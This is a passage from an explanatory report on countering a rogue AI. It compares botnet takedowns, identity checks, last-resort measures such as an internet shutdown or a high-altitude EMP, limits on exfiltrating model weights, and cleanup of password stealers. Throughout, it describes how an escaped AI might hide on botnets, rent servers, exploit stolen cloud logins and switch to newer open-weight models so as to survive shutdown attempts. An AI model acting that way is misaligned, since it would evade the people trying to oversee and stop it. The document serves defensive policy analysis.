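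Botnet takedowns and identity checks would support each other. Identity checks would make it harder for an AI to rent a replacement for a botnet that police had taken down. Takedowns would make the checks more effective, because a botnet can let the AI make purchases through the computers and accounts of real customers.

RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) also considers three last-resort measures that a country might take alone and at short notice against a catastrophic AI spread around the world. These are shutting down the global internet, releasing a specialised AI to fight the rogue one, and exploding a nuclear weapon at high altitude so that its electromagnetic pulse damages electronics over a wide area.

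None of the three options is reliable, according to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), a summary of the paper. All three could do enormous damage and might even provoke nuclear retaliation. The Ukrainian news site 112.ua explains that the internet has so many cables and alternative routes that disconnecting it may be practically impossible.

A botnet takedown does very little harm to bystanders compared with these options. The Sality operation isolated 15,000 machines without disconnecting their owners from the internet. But a takedown could reach only the part of an AI's resources on the botnet, and not, for example, a copy on a rented server that no one had found.

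### Would a hunted AI stay weak?

There is a good argument that an AI in hiding would never become much of a threat. It would have to avoid attention, so it couldn't use large amounts of computing power in any one place. It would keep losing machines and accounts. Meanwhile, AI companies would go on building better models in their own data centres, and defenders could use those models against it.

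The income from past botnets supports this argument. 911 S5 brought in about $22 million a year. At $25 an hour for a server with eight modern graphics processors, that would pay for about 100 servers running all year, or 800 processors. A company may use tens of thousands of processors to train a large model, so even an AI that ran one of the most successful botnets in history would have a small fraction of the computing power of a leading AI company.

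According to the March 2026 report, it is also unlikely that early agents of this kind would escape control and survive. They would have to support themselves, keep pursuing the same goals and resist everyone trying to shut them down or tamper with them.

However, it's far from clear who would have the authority to shut such an AI down. Police can seize a server in their own country and ask for help elsewhere, but they don't always get it. Only ten countries took up Sekoia's offer to remove PlugX, even though it no longer had an operator to defend it. The American warrants used against botnets depend on somebody having committed a computer crime. A court might have to decide how that requirement applies to an AI with no person behind it, or to copies running on computers that the AI had paid for.

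A weak AI might survive for years, as the Sality botnet did, if it caused no more trouble than Sality. It could then improve without capturing more machines, by switching to better open-weight models as they appeared, provided it was willing to hand its work over to a different model.

The sceptics are probably right that a hunted AI would remain far behind the leading companies. It could still do harm, since the GRU needed only about a thousand routers to hide its espionage. Its ability to grow would depend less on its share of the world's computing power than on whether anyone took responsibility for finding it while it was small.

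### Botnets, model weights and cloud accounts

If the main aim is to prevent a rogue AI, spending money on protecting model weights should achieve more than spending the same amount on cleaning infected TV boxes. One proposed safeguard is to limit how much data can leave the developer's computers. If a company allowed only 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need more than three months to copy a 964-gigabyte model. By then someone might have noticed the theft, or the company might have replaced the model with a better one.

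Cleaning up a botnet mostly deprives a rogue AI of cover and some income, both of which it could get elsewhere. Cloud accounts are the next concern, because they offer the hardware that household botnets lack.

The comparison changes for malware that steals passwords. In June 2026, police found more than 24 million stolen logins from about 384,000 computers on the servers they seized, according to the Dutch police's *Operation Endgame*. The logins, an average of more than 60 per computer, were for more than 1.5 million services and companies, and some may well have given access to cloud accounts. The Shadowserver Foundation has passed on data from the StealC seizure so that defenders can clean the computers, according to its *News & Insights*. The police advise victims to change every password they have used on an infected device, because cleaning the device doesn't make a stolen password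 safe.

Removing a password stealer from a few hundred thousand computers could do more for AI safety than dismantling a botnet of several million TV boxes. Police usually, and reasonably, choose targets by the harm criminals are doing now. StealC was already a target for that reason, so they wouldn't have had to choose between reducing current harm and improving AI safety.

Protecting weights can't help with models that anyone can already download. As these models improve, more of the burden of defense will fall on the owners of vulnerable machines and on the companies that rent out computing power.
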